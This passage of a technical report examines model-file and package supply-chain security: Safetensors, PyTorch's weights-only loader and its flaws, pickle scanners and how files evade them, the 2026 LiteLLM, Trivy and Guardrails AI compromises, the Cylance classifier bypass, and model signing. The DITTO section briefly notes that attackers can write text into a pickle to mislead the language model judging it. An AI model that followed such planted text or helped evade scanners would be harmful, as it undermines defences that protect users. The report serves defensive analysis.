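| Restricted loader | PyTorch's weights-only mode | Call approved functions | The loader refuses the file |
| Scanner | ModelScan, PickleScan | Anything, if the user loads it | The file passes or gets a mild warning |

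### Safetensors and its audit

A Safetensors file begins with a JSON header that lists each tensor's name, shape, number type and position. The rest of the file contains the tensors' values. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes Safetensors as the default format for sharing models on the company's hub. The PyTorch Foundation took over the project in April 2026, and the maintainers are working with the PyTorch team to build the format into PyTorch.

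In March 2023, two consultants from Trail of Bits, a security company, spent a week examining the Safetensors library. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) lists ten problems, three of medium severity and none of high severity. The main problem was that the library accepted files with extra data after the last tensor. Someone could therefore make a file that was also valid in another format, and two programs might read it as two different models. A company could then test one model and run the other.

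EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the developers fixed this problem and that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to code execution. EleutherAI, a research group, commissioned the audit with Hugging Face and Stability AI. The title is stronger than a week's work can justify, although the post acknowledges that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. Kellas and colleagues mention "independent security audits", but both sources they cite describe this single audit.

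The auditors also objected to the JSON header, because the JSON standard doesn't specify how to handle a name that appears twice. Hugging Face's library rejects such a file, but other libraries keep one of the two entries, so two programs could load different weights from the same file. The auditors recommended replacing JSON in the next version of the format. Hugging Face's 2026 description of the format still includes a JSON header, so it is safest to check a model with the library the product will use to load it.

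Safetensors stores only weights, so a program must get the code for the model's structure elsewhere, usually from an installed library. The format also doesn't help detect a backdoor in the weights. People often reintroduce pickles later, too. Kellas and colleagues describe users who download a Safetensors model, train it further and publish the result with an extra pickle that records their training settings.

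### PyTorch's weights-only mode

PyTorch introduced its restricted loader, the weights-only mode, in version 1.13 in late 2022. The mode replaces Python's pickle interpreter with a stricter one that imports and calls only approved functions, mostly those needed to rebuild ordinary tensors. Users at first had to turn the mode on themselves, but PyTorch made it the default in version 2.6, released on January 29, 2025 (PyTorch, 2025).

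In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained the decision with a case at ByteDance, where an intern attacked the company's training runs by putting malicious code in model checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training). The usual advice to avoid files from strangers would not have helped, because these came from a colleague.

The same post warned that some files would stop loading. Files of plain weights would load as before, but files containing a whole model, including its structure, would fail unless the user turned the mode off. Other files needed a few extra functions, which the user could approve one at a time by following the error messages.

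An allowlist blocks some legitimate models because its developers can't foresee every function a model will need. Kellas and colleagues were able to analyze 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickles. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model called a function that wasn't on PyTorch's list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Many of the missing functions came from well-known libraries such as NumPy.

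Users can easily approve a function, but few can judge whether it is safe, and some libraries have made the choice for them. Flair, a library for analyzing text, turns off the weights-only mode so that its models will load. Hugging Face displayed a scanner's warning about suspicious functions in one Flair model, which has had more than a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues concluded that the model was harmless, but only after reading its instructions and then Flair's source code.

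### Two flaws in the safe mode

On April 18, 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) reported that a malicious file could run code even in weights-only mode. The flaw scored 9.3 on CVSS version 4 and affected every version of PyTorch before 2.6.0. PyTorch had released the fix 11 weeks earlier, in the same version that made the mode the default. The flaw therefore affected everyone who had turned the mode on during the two years when it was optional, but not people who first got it by updating to 2.6.

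The people who used this mode were the careful ones, who knew that pickles were dangerous and relied on it for protection. It was meant to load weights from a stranger's file without letting the file run code, and OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), which contains Ji'an Zhou's original report, notes that PyTorch's documentation described it as safe. Without the mode, some of these users would have refused to load a stranger's pickle at all, so the flaw left them worse off than if the mode had not existed.

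The developers of vLLM, a program for running large language models on servers, had also relied on the promise when they fixed a flaw of their own by turning on PyTorch's safe-loading mode. The fix did not protect servers with an older PyTorch, and Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* rates the remaining problem 9.8 in severity. The setting in vLLM was correct, but its safety depended on a library that another team maintained.

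Zhou also discovered CVE-2026-24747. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the weights-only mode failed to check some of a file's instructions and the stated size of its data, so a malicious file could corrupt memory and possibly run code. This time the flaw also affected people who had kept the default setting. Its severity score was 8.8. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0, and OSV published the details on January 27, 2026. Positive Technologies' *CVE-2026-24747* goes further than OSV, calling the flaw "fully weaponized".

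An allowlist limits which functions a file can call, but the loader still interprets instructions that an attacker wrote. Mistakes in the loader can be as serious as the memory errors in runtimes such as llama.cpp. Safe loading also covers only the functions that use it. *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (ez-lbz, March 2026) reported that PyTorch's separate function for loading exported models gave users no way to require safe loading and could fall back on ordinary pickle.

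PyTorch's weights-only mode still makes programs that have to read pickles much safer. It blocked every malicious file in the largest public test of such loaders. But users need PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, and they should isolate the loader as they would any other program that reads hostile files.

### Asking before running a repository's code

Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to get the user's consent before running the Python code that comes with some models. In 2026, researchers published flaws in how two of the libraries check for that consent.

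Diffusers, a library for image-generating models, has about seven million downloads a month. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) covers three flaws described by the security company Zafran, with severity scores of 7.5 to 8.8. Diffusers checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another, so a malicious repository could get code past the check and run it without the user's consent. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 on May 1 by moving the check to the loading step. Users had almost three months to update before Zafran published its findings in late July.

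The flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models, was less serious. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) explains that one function saved a repository's code to the user's disk before asking for permission. The library didn't run the code unless the user agreed, but the file stayed on the disk even if the user refused. CERT/CC warned that in some setups, the library might use that file when the user later loaded a trusted model. The flaw affected versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. Hugging Face had offered no patch or statement by September 1, when CERT/CC published its note and advised users to inspect or clear the folder where the library keeps such files.

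PyTorch has tightened a similar check. Its function for downloading models from code repositories used to give only a warning before running code from an untrusted repository. It now asks for confirmation first, according to NewReleases' *pypi torch 2.11.0*.

### What scanners miss

Scanners suit a model hub because they leave users free to load any file. Hugging Face runs PickleScan on uploaded pickle files and shows the result on the model's page.

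A denylist misses hostile models because its maintainers must anticipate every dangerous function. Python has many functions, and each installed library adds more. An attacker needs only one that isn't on the list, or a harmless-looking one that leads to a forbidden one. When Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan, another scanner that Hugging Face uses, it missed nine malicious files, five of them because they called functions not on its list.

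Adding more functions to the list leads to more false positives, because harmless models use some of the same functions as malware. For example, a function that looks up part of an object by name is useful to attackers, but YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, also uses it to rebuild part of its network. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 of the recent popular pickles that Hugging Face's scan had labeled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Many users who keep seeing warnings on harmless models will learn to ignore the warnings.

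In December 2025, JFrog published three flaws that let malicious files get past PickleScan, each with a severity of 9.3. Two arose because the scanner and the loader interpreted the same file differently, and the third came from a gap in the scanner's list. The maintainer had fixed all three in version 0.0.31 on September 2, three months before JFrog's post, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* called them zero-days. NVD's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025), the official entry for one of them, had been public since September 17.

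Updating PickleScan fixes those three flaws, but any scanner that opens files with its own code can still read them differently from the loader. A scanner may also fail to read a file at all. Qin and colleagues found ModelScan could not finish scanning about a fifth of the 1,051 models in their test. If a hub or a company treats a missing result as a clean one, it lets those models through unchecked.

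### PickleBall's custom allowlists

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to solve the allowlist's main problem: one list has to serve every library. PickleBall makes a separate list for each library by reading its source code, starting from the model's definition, and collecting the functions and object types that rebuilding such a model could require. When someone loads a file, PickleBall blocks everything not on that library's list. If a harmless file refers to something the analysis missed, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it.

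The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Others had found nearly all the malicious files on Hugging Face.

| Tool | Harmless models accepted | Malicious models stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 201 (79.8%) | 84 (100%) |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 157 (62.3%) | 84 (100%) |
| ModelScan | 236 (93.7%) | 75 (89.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 252 (100%) | 44 (52.4%) |

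Both loaders stopped every attack but rejected many harmless models, while the two scanners accepted most or all of the harmless models but missed some attacks. PickleBall's results varied widely by library. Of the 51 harmless models it failed to load, 44 were from two versions of YOLO, partly because the files used inconsistent names for the same functions. Outside YOLO, PickleBall loaded 182 of 189 models, or 96%. It would suit a company that uses one of those other libraries, but most of the models at a company that uses YOLO would fail to load.

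PickleBall's perfect score against malicious files calls for some caution, because nobody had designed those files to defeat it. Qin and colleagues later examined the same 84 files and concluded that one was harmless. PickleBall's lists also allow more functions than necessary, with at least 61 on each list, while the models in the test called between 2 and 11. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find a harmful way to combine permitted functions, though they know of no such attack.

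PickleBall increased unpickling time by an average of 2.62% compared with the version of pickle written in Python. Most programs use a faster version written in C, so the slowdown in practice could be greater. The slowdown hardly matters for a product that loads its model once, at startup.

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) objects that PickleBall trusts the library it analyzes, so a compromised library would produce a compromised list. That is true, but anyone who loads the model also runs the library, so a compromised library could attack them directly. Maintenance is a bigger practical problem. Users need a new list whenever the library changes, and PickleBall's developers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the tool could analyze them.

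### SafePickle, a classifier that checks models

SafePickle is itself a learned classifier. It breaks a pickle file down into instructions without running them, calculates the percentage of each kind, and passes these percentages to a model that labels the file harmless or malicious. It doesn't consider which functions the file calls. Ohayon and colleagues trained it using a collection of 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face.

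On files from that collection, the best version of SafePickle caught 87.5% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the harmless ones. These rates are consistent with a test on a fifth of the collection, in which it caught 14 of 16 malicious files and wrongly flagged four of 130 harmless ones. By the usual formula, those counts give an F1 score of 82%, but the paper reports 90.01%. The higher figure matches the average of the 82% score and the equivalent score for harmless files. The comparison with older scanners is therefore uneven, because the paper's scores for PickleScan and ClamAV count only malicious files. SafePickle would still come first on this collection with 82%, since the best of the older scanners scored 63%.

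SafePickle did worse on files from PickleBall's collection, where it caught 93% of the malicious files but flagged 39% of the harmless ones. PickleScan caught 97% and flagged only 7%. The SafePickle paper reports F1 scores of 81.22% for SafePickle and 86.79% for PickleScan on this test, but its abstract mentions only that SafePickle beat PickleBall's 76.09%. SafePickle's 81.22% also looks too high, because its detection and false-positive rates would give a score of about 59% on the 82 malicious and 255 harmless files that the paper lists.

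SafePickle checks a file in less than a millisecond, and it detected all nine malicious files in a set modeled on ones that other researchers had designed to evade scanners. It could be a useful second check on files that PickleScan can't open.

But a company that installs it adds another set of training data, weights, feature code and packages to its trusted computing base, to check a model that already came with all of these. The researchers used scikit-learn, a Python library whose users commonly save their models as pickles, so the company may have to load one pickle to check others unless it chooses another format. The code is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect it, although the researchers have published their dataset.

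Such a classifier also needs regular updates. Promptfoo, which developed a competing scanner, points out that new versions of Python or a library change which pickle instructions appear in ordinary models. SafePickle's false-positive rate could therefore rise even if attackers did nothing. Attackers also control the proportions the classifier measures, and Ohayon and colleagues leave the study of deliberate manipulation to future work.

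Like SnortML, SafePickle is safest when it can only add a warning. If someone turns off the restricted loader because of a good score, the classifier becomes the only protection.

### DITTO, which asks a language model

DITTO, from October 2026, checks how a file uses a function as well as which function it calls. Qin and colleagues designed it to follow a pickle's instructions step by step and record any risky action without carrying it out. It then discards the routine steps and sends the rest to a large language model, which is used to assess whether they look like the normal steps for rebuilding a model. This lets DITTO accept the YOLO files that use the suspicious lookup function for an ordinary purpose.

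In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones (0.7%), for an F1 score of 0.966. PickleScan also caught every malicious model among the files it could scan, but it flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. Across three collections, PickleScan's false-positive rate ranged from 7% to 100%, with the highest rate on SafePickle's collection, so a buyer should test any scanner on the kinds of model the company uses.

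If one model in 2,600 is malicious, as in Ali and Case's scan of Hugging Face, DITTO would raise about 18 false alarms for each malicious model it detects, and PickleScan about 750. Staff could review 18 reports, especially since DITTO lists the steps it flagged as suspicious.

DITTO's verdict depends on the language model it consults. The original setup used an open DeepSeek model through an outside company's service. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly harmless demonstrations of an attack. With a small Gemini model, it made no mistakes. In 7 of the 20 false alarms from three runs of the original setup, the language model labeled the file malicious even though its own explanation described the file as harmless.

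A company that uses DITTO this way has to trust the language model, the service that runs it and its connection to that service. It also has to decide what happens to a file when the service is down. An attacker can also write text into a pickle to mislead the language model. DITTO caught the one such attempt the researchers describe, but they acknowledge that a more skillful one might work. A scan takes about four seconds, compared with a quarter of a second or less for older scanners. That is acceptable for checking a new model before a team adopts it, which is the best use for a tool like this.

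### What a security vendor can do

A hub has to accept models in many formats from millions of people, and blocking every pickle that PyTorch's safe mode can't load would break models that many people use. A security vendor has a much easier problem because it decides which models its product loads.

The vendor can therefore choose one data-only format and leave the code for reading pickles out of the product, so flaws in PyTorch's safe mode can't affect customers. This works well for a neural network, where the vendor can put the code for the network's structure in the product and keep only the numbers in the model file. A classifier built from decision trees is harder to store in Safetensors and may need a format such as ONNX, whose more complicated files require more code to read and more patches over the years.

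If the original model is a pickle, the vendor has to convert it. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the conversion script supplied with Safetensors loaded pickles without any restriction, so a malicious model could run its code on the machine doing the conversion. The vendor should convert the model on an isolated machine with no passwords or network access, keep only the new file, and erase the machine afterward. It should then run both models on the same inputs, with the original still isolated, to check that the scores match.

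Because a vendor also knows what its own model should contain, its product can reject any file in which a tensor has an unexpected name, shape or number type. A general-purpose loader can't do this because it has to accept any model. The product should also reject values that aren't ordinary numbers. The auditors noted that Safetensors does not check for NaN ("not a number"), a special value that programs use for results such as zero divided by zero. One NaN among the weights can turn every score into NaN, and in most programming languages, testing whether NaN is above a threshold gives false. A mail filter that blocked only messages scoring above its threshold would then deliver every message.

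## The LiteLLM and Guardrails AI package compromises of 2026

A vendor that stores its model in a data-only format still has to install the packages used with the model, and those packages contain executable code. In 2026, attackers put credential-stealing code into official releases of two Python packages for working with language models, LiteLLM and Guardrails AI. The attackers probably reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner.

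LiteLLM routes requests from a company's applications to language models from many providers. Guardrails AI checks a chatbot's inputs and outputs, roughly as a mail scanner checks email, and uses learned classifiers in some configurations. Trivy, made by Aqua Security, checks software for known vulnerabilities without needing a learned model.

All three tools run on systems that hold valuable secrets. A LiteLLM server holds the keys that give a company access to its language models. Trivy often runs in a build pipeline, the automated system that tests software after each change and publishes new releases. Pipelines need credentials to publish releases, so a malicious program inside one may be able to steal those credentials.

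### From Trivy to LiteLLM

In late February, someone stole a token with privileged access to Trivy, according to a timeline by Robert. Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials. But Aqua later said the replacement had not fully cut off the attacker's access, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers hijacked Trivy GitHub Actions to steal CI/CD secrets*.

At about 17:43 UTC on March 19, the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and tampered with the ready-made step that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. Developers usually select the step's version by its tag, a label that anyone with write access can move to different code. The attacker moved 75 of the 76 tags, according to the security mailing list Openwall (2026). Pipelines that had used the same tag for months could therefore run the attacker's code without anyone changing a setting.

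Aqua Security removed the malicious files about three hours later. On March 22 the attacker published two more malicious versions, and Aqua concluded that the attacker had regained access.

LiteLLM 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and 1.82.8 followed soon after. Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys and other secrets, and sent them to the attacker. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker seems to have uploaded the releases directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process. The source code on GitHub was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the attack.

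The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), a notice issued on July 2, attributes the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises to the same criminal group. It is less certain how the attackers got from Trivy to LiteLLM. LiteLLM believes its compromise began with Trivy, which it used for security scans. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that LiteLLM's pipeline automatically installed the compromised scanner. But BoostSecurity checked the log of the job that seemed most likely to have installed it and found that the job had not installed the compromised version, 0.69.4. LiteLLM's credentials may have leaked through another job.

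### Time online and number of victims

LiteLLM reported that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which blocks further downloads. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the versions 1 hour and 12 minutes later.

The number of downloads supports PyPI's longer figure. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, or 68,000 in 40 minutes, but the malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times. The normal total for the longer period would be about 258,000. PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the newest version.

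Hundreds of bots flooded the public GitHub discussion warning about the release, according to *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) by FutureSearch, the group that first reported the release to PyPI. The owner's account then closed the discussion, and FutureSearch suspected that the attacker controlled that account too.

Nobody has published a confirmed number of victims. CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) describes the security company's August estimate that more than 2,500 organizations and about 434,000 build pipelines were exposed. CloudSEK calls this "reconstructed exposure" and warns that the malicious code did not necessarily run in every pipeline it counted. SC Media's headline described the organizations as "impacted", although the article includes CloudSEK's caveat. The pipeline estimate is more than three times the number of malicious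 LiteLLM downloads that PyPI recorded. Some pipelines may have received LiteLLM from a company's own stored copy, but most of the 434,000 probably never ran the malicious versions.

The FBI notice gives no count, but it reports that the group has published victims' names and threatened to release stolen data. It also warns that criminals may use the stolen credentials long after the theft. Removing the bad package is therefore not enough, and LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential that had been on the machine.

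### Guardrails AI 0.10.1

The malicious Guardrails AI release appeared on PyPI on May 11 at about 6 p.m. Pacific time. The project's advisory, *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (OSV, 2026), reports that security researchers identified it within about two hours and that PyPI then quarantined the project. The advisory tells people to check whether they installed version 0.10.1 on May 11. Many server logs use UTC, however, and in UTC the release appeared at about 1 a.m. on May 12, so an administrator who searched such a log for May 11 would have missed every installation.

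The Guardrails AI project found no requests to its servers from the malicious version and no evidence that anyone had taken user data through its systems. These findings don't rule out harm to users who installed the package, because the code ran on their machines and had no need to contact Guardrails AI. The advisory therefore tells those users to treat their machines as potentially compromised.

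The quarantine also kept people from installing the older, safe version of Guardrails AI from PyPI, so the project told them to get it from GitHub. A product that downloaded the package each time it started could have failed during the quarantine without ever receiving the malicious release.

Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* traces the compromise to an employee's stolen GitHub token, based on a longer advisory by the project. The thief used the token to start automated jobs in several of the project's repositories, which exposed the credentials for publishing releases. Gurucul does not explain how the thief got the token.

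In OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), Google's open-source security team attributes the release to TeamPCP, which the FBI blames for the LiteLLM attack. The team also links the release to a worm that steals credentials and uses them to infect other packages. The project's advisory in OSV names no attacker. TeamPCP could have found the employee's token among the credentials it stole in March, but no public evidence shows that it did.

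### What a guard adds to the package list

Neither attack altered any model weights. LiteLLM contains only code for calling models that run elsewhere, and Gurucul found that the attacker had changed a single code file in Guardrails AI. A company could have tested its classifier extensively and verified the signature on its weights without detecting either attack.

A company that used no machine-learning models could still have lost its credentials in the March attack if it scanned its software with Trivy. It makes sense, then, to judge a learned guard, like any other software, partly by how many packages it adds.

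To find that number, a team can install its product in an empty environment with and without the guard and compare the two package lists. The lists have to include indirect dependencies, which are packages that other packages bring with them. LiteLLM warned that some people might have received its malicious versions as an indirect dependency.

The number of packages a guard needs depends on how the team configures it. Guardrails AI distributes its individual checks as separate packages through Guardrails Hub, so counting only the main framework would give too low a number. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) describes a flaw that let anyone who could publish a malicious package on the Hub run code on the computer of each person who installed it.

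LiteLLM's support for Mistral, a French developer of language models, shows that software can gain a feature without adding dependencies. On May 11, the worm that Google's team links to the Guardrails AI release also infected version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, Mistral's official Python package. LiteLLM (2026) explained that it connects to Mistral with the same general web library it uses for every other provider. The malicious version therefore could not reach users through LiteLLM. However, this approach requires LiteLLM to write its own code for each provider and update it when the provider changes something.

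Each package gives at least one more group of people the ability to run code inside the product, and the number of packages is easy to check before and after a change. A short dependency list can still be unsafe, because one package from a team that guards its credentials badly can be a greater risk than ten from careful teams.

### Pinned versions and hashes

Developers can protect themselves from a bad new release by pinning, or specifying an exact version of each package. In March, pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs to run. LiteLLM had pinned the image's dependencies, so it never fetched the malicious packages from PyPI.

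Pinning a package to a version number gives weak protection if someone can change what that number refers to, as the attacker did with Trivy's tags. Adding a hash of the file gives stronger protection, because the installer then rejects a file whose contents have changed. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists the version and hash of every package, and notes that the common command `pip freeze` records only the versions. For steps in GitHub pipelines, the FBI recommends pinning to the hash of a specific commit instead of a tag.

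A hash check confirms only that a file matches the one the developer chose earlier. If a developer creates a lock file during the two hours when a malicious release is available, the installer will install the malware every time. Pinned packages also stop receiving security fixes until someone updates the pinned versions.

### Waiting before an upgrade

Developers can reduce the chance of choosing a bad release by refusing packages that are only a few days old. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and uses three days as its example. The FBI suggests seven. In these cases, a single day would have been enough:

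| Malicious release | How the attacker published it | Time until detection or quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Direct upload | Quarantined after 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx, another package TeamPCP attacked | Exposed publishing token | Quarantined after 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Guardrails AI 0.10.1 | Stolen publishing credentials | Detected within about 2 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | The project's own pipeline | Frozen after 1 hour 43 minutes |

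If everyone waited to install new releases, fewer people would run them early and notice something strange. But outside researchers regularly scan new packages for PyPI, so detection doesn't depend entirely on early victims. A delay would be less effective against malware that stayed inactive for a month. It also would not have helped with Trivy's altered tags if the tool enforcing the delay measured age from the original release date, since most of those versions were not new.

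The main drawback of delaying updates is that security fixes arrive late. llama.cpp's November fix came out two days before the flaw became public, so a seven-day delay would have left a company exposed for five days after disclosure. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, avoid this by exempting security updates from the delay by default.

### Short-lived publishing credentials

Pinning and waiting protect the people who install packages, but the publisher's best protection is to have no lasting credential for an attacker to steal. An ordinary PyPI token works until someone cancels it, so a thief can wait to use it. In September 2025, PyPI (2025) reported that attackers had changed the automated jobs of many GitHub projects to send them the projects' PyPI tokens. The attackers obtained some tokens but apparently never used them on PyPI, which canceled the affected tokens.

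PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishers, gives an approved build system a new short-lived token for each release. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted it after the March attacks. It makes similar attacks much harder because an attacker can no longer steal a publishing token and use it elsewhere weeks later.

An attacker who controls the build system can still use it to publish malware. On May 11, the day of the Guardrails AI attack, an attacker exploited a misconfigured pipeline to publish malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a JavaScript project. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) points out that the releases carried valid signatures and provenance, a verifiable record of a package's origin. The record was accurate because TanStack's own pipeline had built the malware.

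### Build isolation and LiteLLM's second compromise

Build isolation separates the systems that test code from the one that can publish it, so that a compromised scanner can't reach the publishing credentials. After the March compromise, LiteLLM's founders set out plans for build isolation in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). According to LiteLLM, the new pipeline ran security scans in isolated environments and moved releases to a separate repository.

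On October 21, attackers nevertheless published another malicious version, 1.107.0. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the release and to approve it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May 27, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally put the master key for an experimental system in a public repository. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that they needed to cancel the exposed keys, but they never canceled the master key.

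On October 10 the attacker used the key to enter the experimental system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. With the owner's access, the attacker ran jobs that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

The isolation slowed the attacker down. The release repository had strict approval rules, and the attacker tried and failed to get a malicious change approved there. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions. Normally, a release also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but that week the company had let any two engineers start and approve releases to publish fixes faster. The attacker had tokens for two engineers. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's token could have removed the device requirement anyway.

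LiteLLM's pipeline then built and signed the malicious release, so it would have passed a customer's signature check. The official Docker images, which had been safe in March, were malicious this time. PyPI releases were frozen by 13:23 UTC, but the images stayed up for almost another hour while LiteLLM woke the people who had access to remove them.

Both Aqua and LiteLLM knew about exposed credentials before the attacker used them to publish malware. Aqua had 18 days between disclosing the first theft and the March 19 attack, and LiteLLM had more than four months to revoke its master key. Isolation can't make up for leaving exposed credentials active if one stolen token can turn the isolation off. The owner's account therefore needs at least as much protection as the release system, and no experimental server should hold that account's token.

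In November, LiteLLM began signing releases with temporary keys instead of a stored one. This leaves attackers one less secret to steal, although they could still obtain a valid signature by hijacking the pipeline.

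## Auditing a model: Cylance and the limits of inspection

An analyst who opened the malicious LiteLLM release could read the code that stole passwords. A mistake in a model's weights is harder to find, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. In 2019, outside researchers found such a mistake in the antivirus product of Cylance, owned by BlackBerry. Its neural network was too likely to classify files as safe if they resembled a particular computer game.

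### The Cylance finding

Cylance's product, PROTECT, used the network to label programs as malicious or harmless. Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, published its finding on July 18, 2019. Skylight's summary, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that disguised versions of all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019, and of close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, got past the product. According to SC Media, the bias arose because Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's programs on a list of trusted files, perhaps to avoid false positives.

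CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) lists the bypass's reported success rate as about 85% and says that Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. The note doesn't explain the difference, but it concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

Cylance replied that the flaw misled the model only "in limited circumstances", as SecurityWeek reported, and disputed Skylight's description of a "universal bypass". Cylance had a point about the word "universal", but customers would still have reason to worry if the disguise worked on only half of all malware. In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb (2019) criticized Skylight for publishing without telling Cylance first, which left the company no time to prepare a fix.

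Cylance had a fix ready three days later. The fix added checks for tampering, changed the model so that a few features could not dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center did not expect this to solve the problem, because it thought attackers could "almost certainly" still manipulate the remaining features enough to evade detection. It based this on research into image recognition and knew of no public evidence about program files. The later attack on Magika suggests that the concern was reasonable.

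The note lists no CVE number and no severity score. A customer who tracked security flaws by CVE number would have missed this one.

### Why a rule is easier to review

If a rules-only scanner had an exception for files resembling the game, a reviewer could find the rule, see that it was too broad, and narrow it without affecting anything else. In a neural network, the same exception is usually spread across many weights that also affect the verdicts on other files, so the developers have to change the model and then check that they haven't made it worse at something else.

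Mistakes in readable code and rules can also go unnoticed for a long time, as ClamAV's old unpacking flaw did. But someone who looks at the right line can usually explain what is wrong with it.

Skylight's work also shows that outsiders can find mistakes in a model. The researchers studied how the product extracted features from files and how the model used them, and the CERT Coordination Center expected the same approach to work on other companies' products. But the researchers could not show that the model had no other mistakes like the one involving the game.

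An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed it. Malware seldom resembles a game unless someone disguises it as one, so a random sample would contain few or no such files.

### Four questions for an audit

A buyer who wants to audit a model has four separate questions to answer, and no tool answers them all.

| Question | Main tool | What a good result establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
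| Is this the file the supplier released? | Digital signature | Who signed it, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the model is any good |
| What went into it? | AI bill of materials and provenance records | What the supplier has declared | Whether the declaration is true and complete |
| Does it perform as claimed? | Independent test | Error rates on the test files | Behavior on rare or hostile inputs |
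| Does it hide unwanted behavior? | Inspection of weights | Some faults, if the inspector finds them | Whether others remain |

### Signed model files

A model often consists of several files, and an altered settings file or chat template can do as much harm as altered weights. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, therefore supports a standard that covers the whole set. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a separate signature file that lists a hash of every file in the model, with one digital signature over the list. The customer's software checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them, and the check fails if even one byte has changed.

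Publishers can sign with their own keys or use Sigstore, a service first built for open-source software. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, explain how Sigstore lets publishers sign without storing a key. The publisher creates a temporary key, logs in through a company such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a certificate that typically lasts ten minutes. After signing, the publisher no longer needs the key. Sigstore records each signature in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but a publisher that watches it can notice a signature that someone else made in its name.

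Signing a small model takes very little time. Meiklejohn and colleagues signed a 14-gigabyte model in 1.36 seconds on a large server. Their largest model, at 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent reading and hashing the files. For a classifier as small as Magika, most of the time would go to recording the signature in the log, which takes about half a second.

The customer still has to decide whose signature to accept. The person who uploaded the fake Privacy Filter could have given it a valid signature. A valid signature also doesn't help if an attacker controls the supplier's release system. In LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, the company's own pipeline signed the malicious version 1.107.0.

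The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model when training ends and again at publication, since an insider could alter it in between. The coalition, an industry group, acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee performance or robustness. Its claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" goes too far, because a signature proves who released a faulty model and so could also help a customer hold that supplier responsible.

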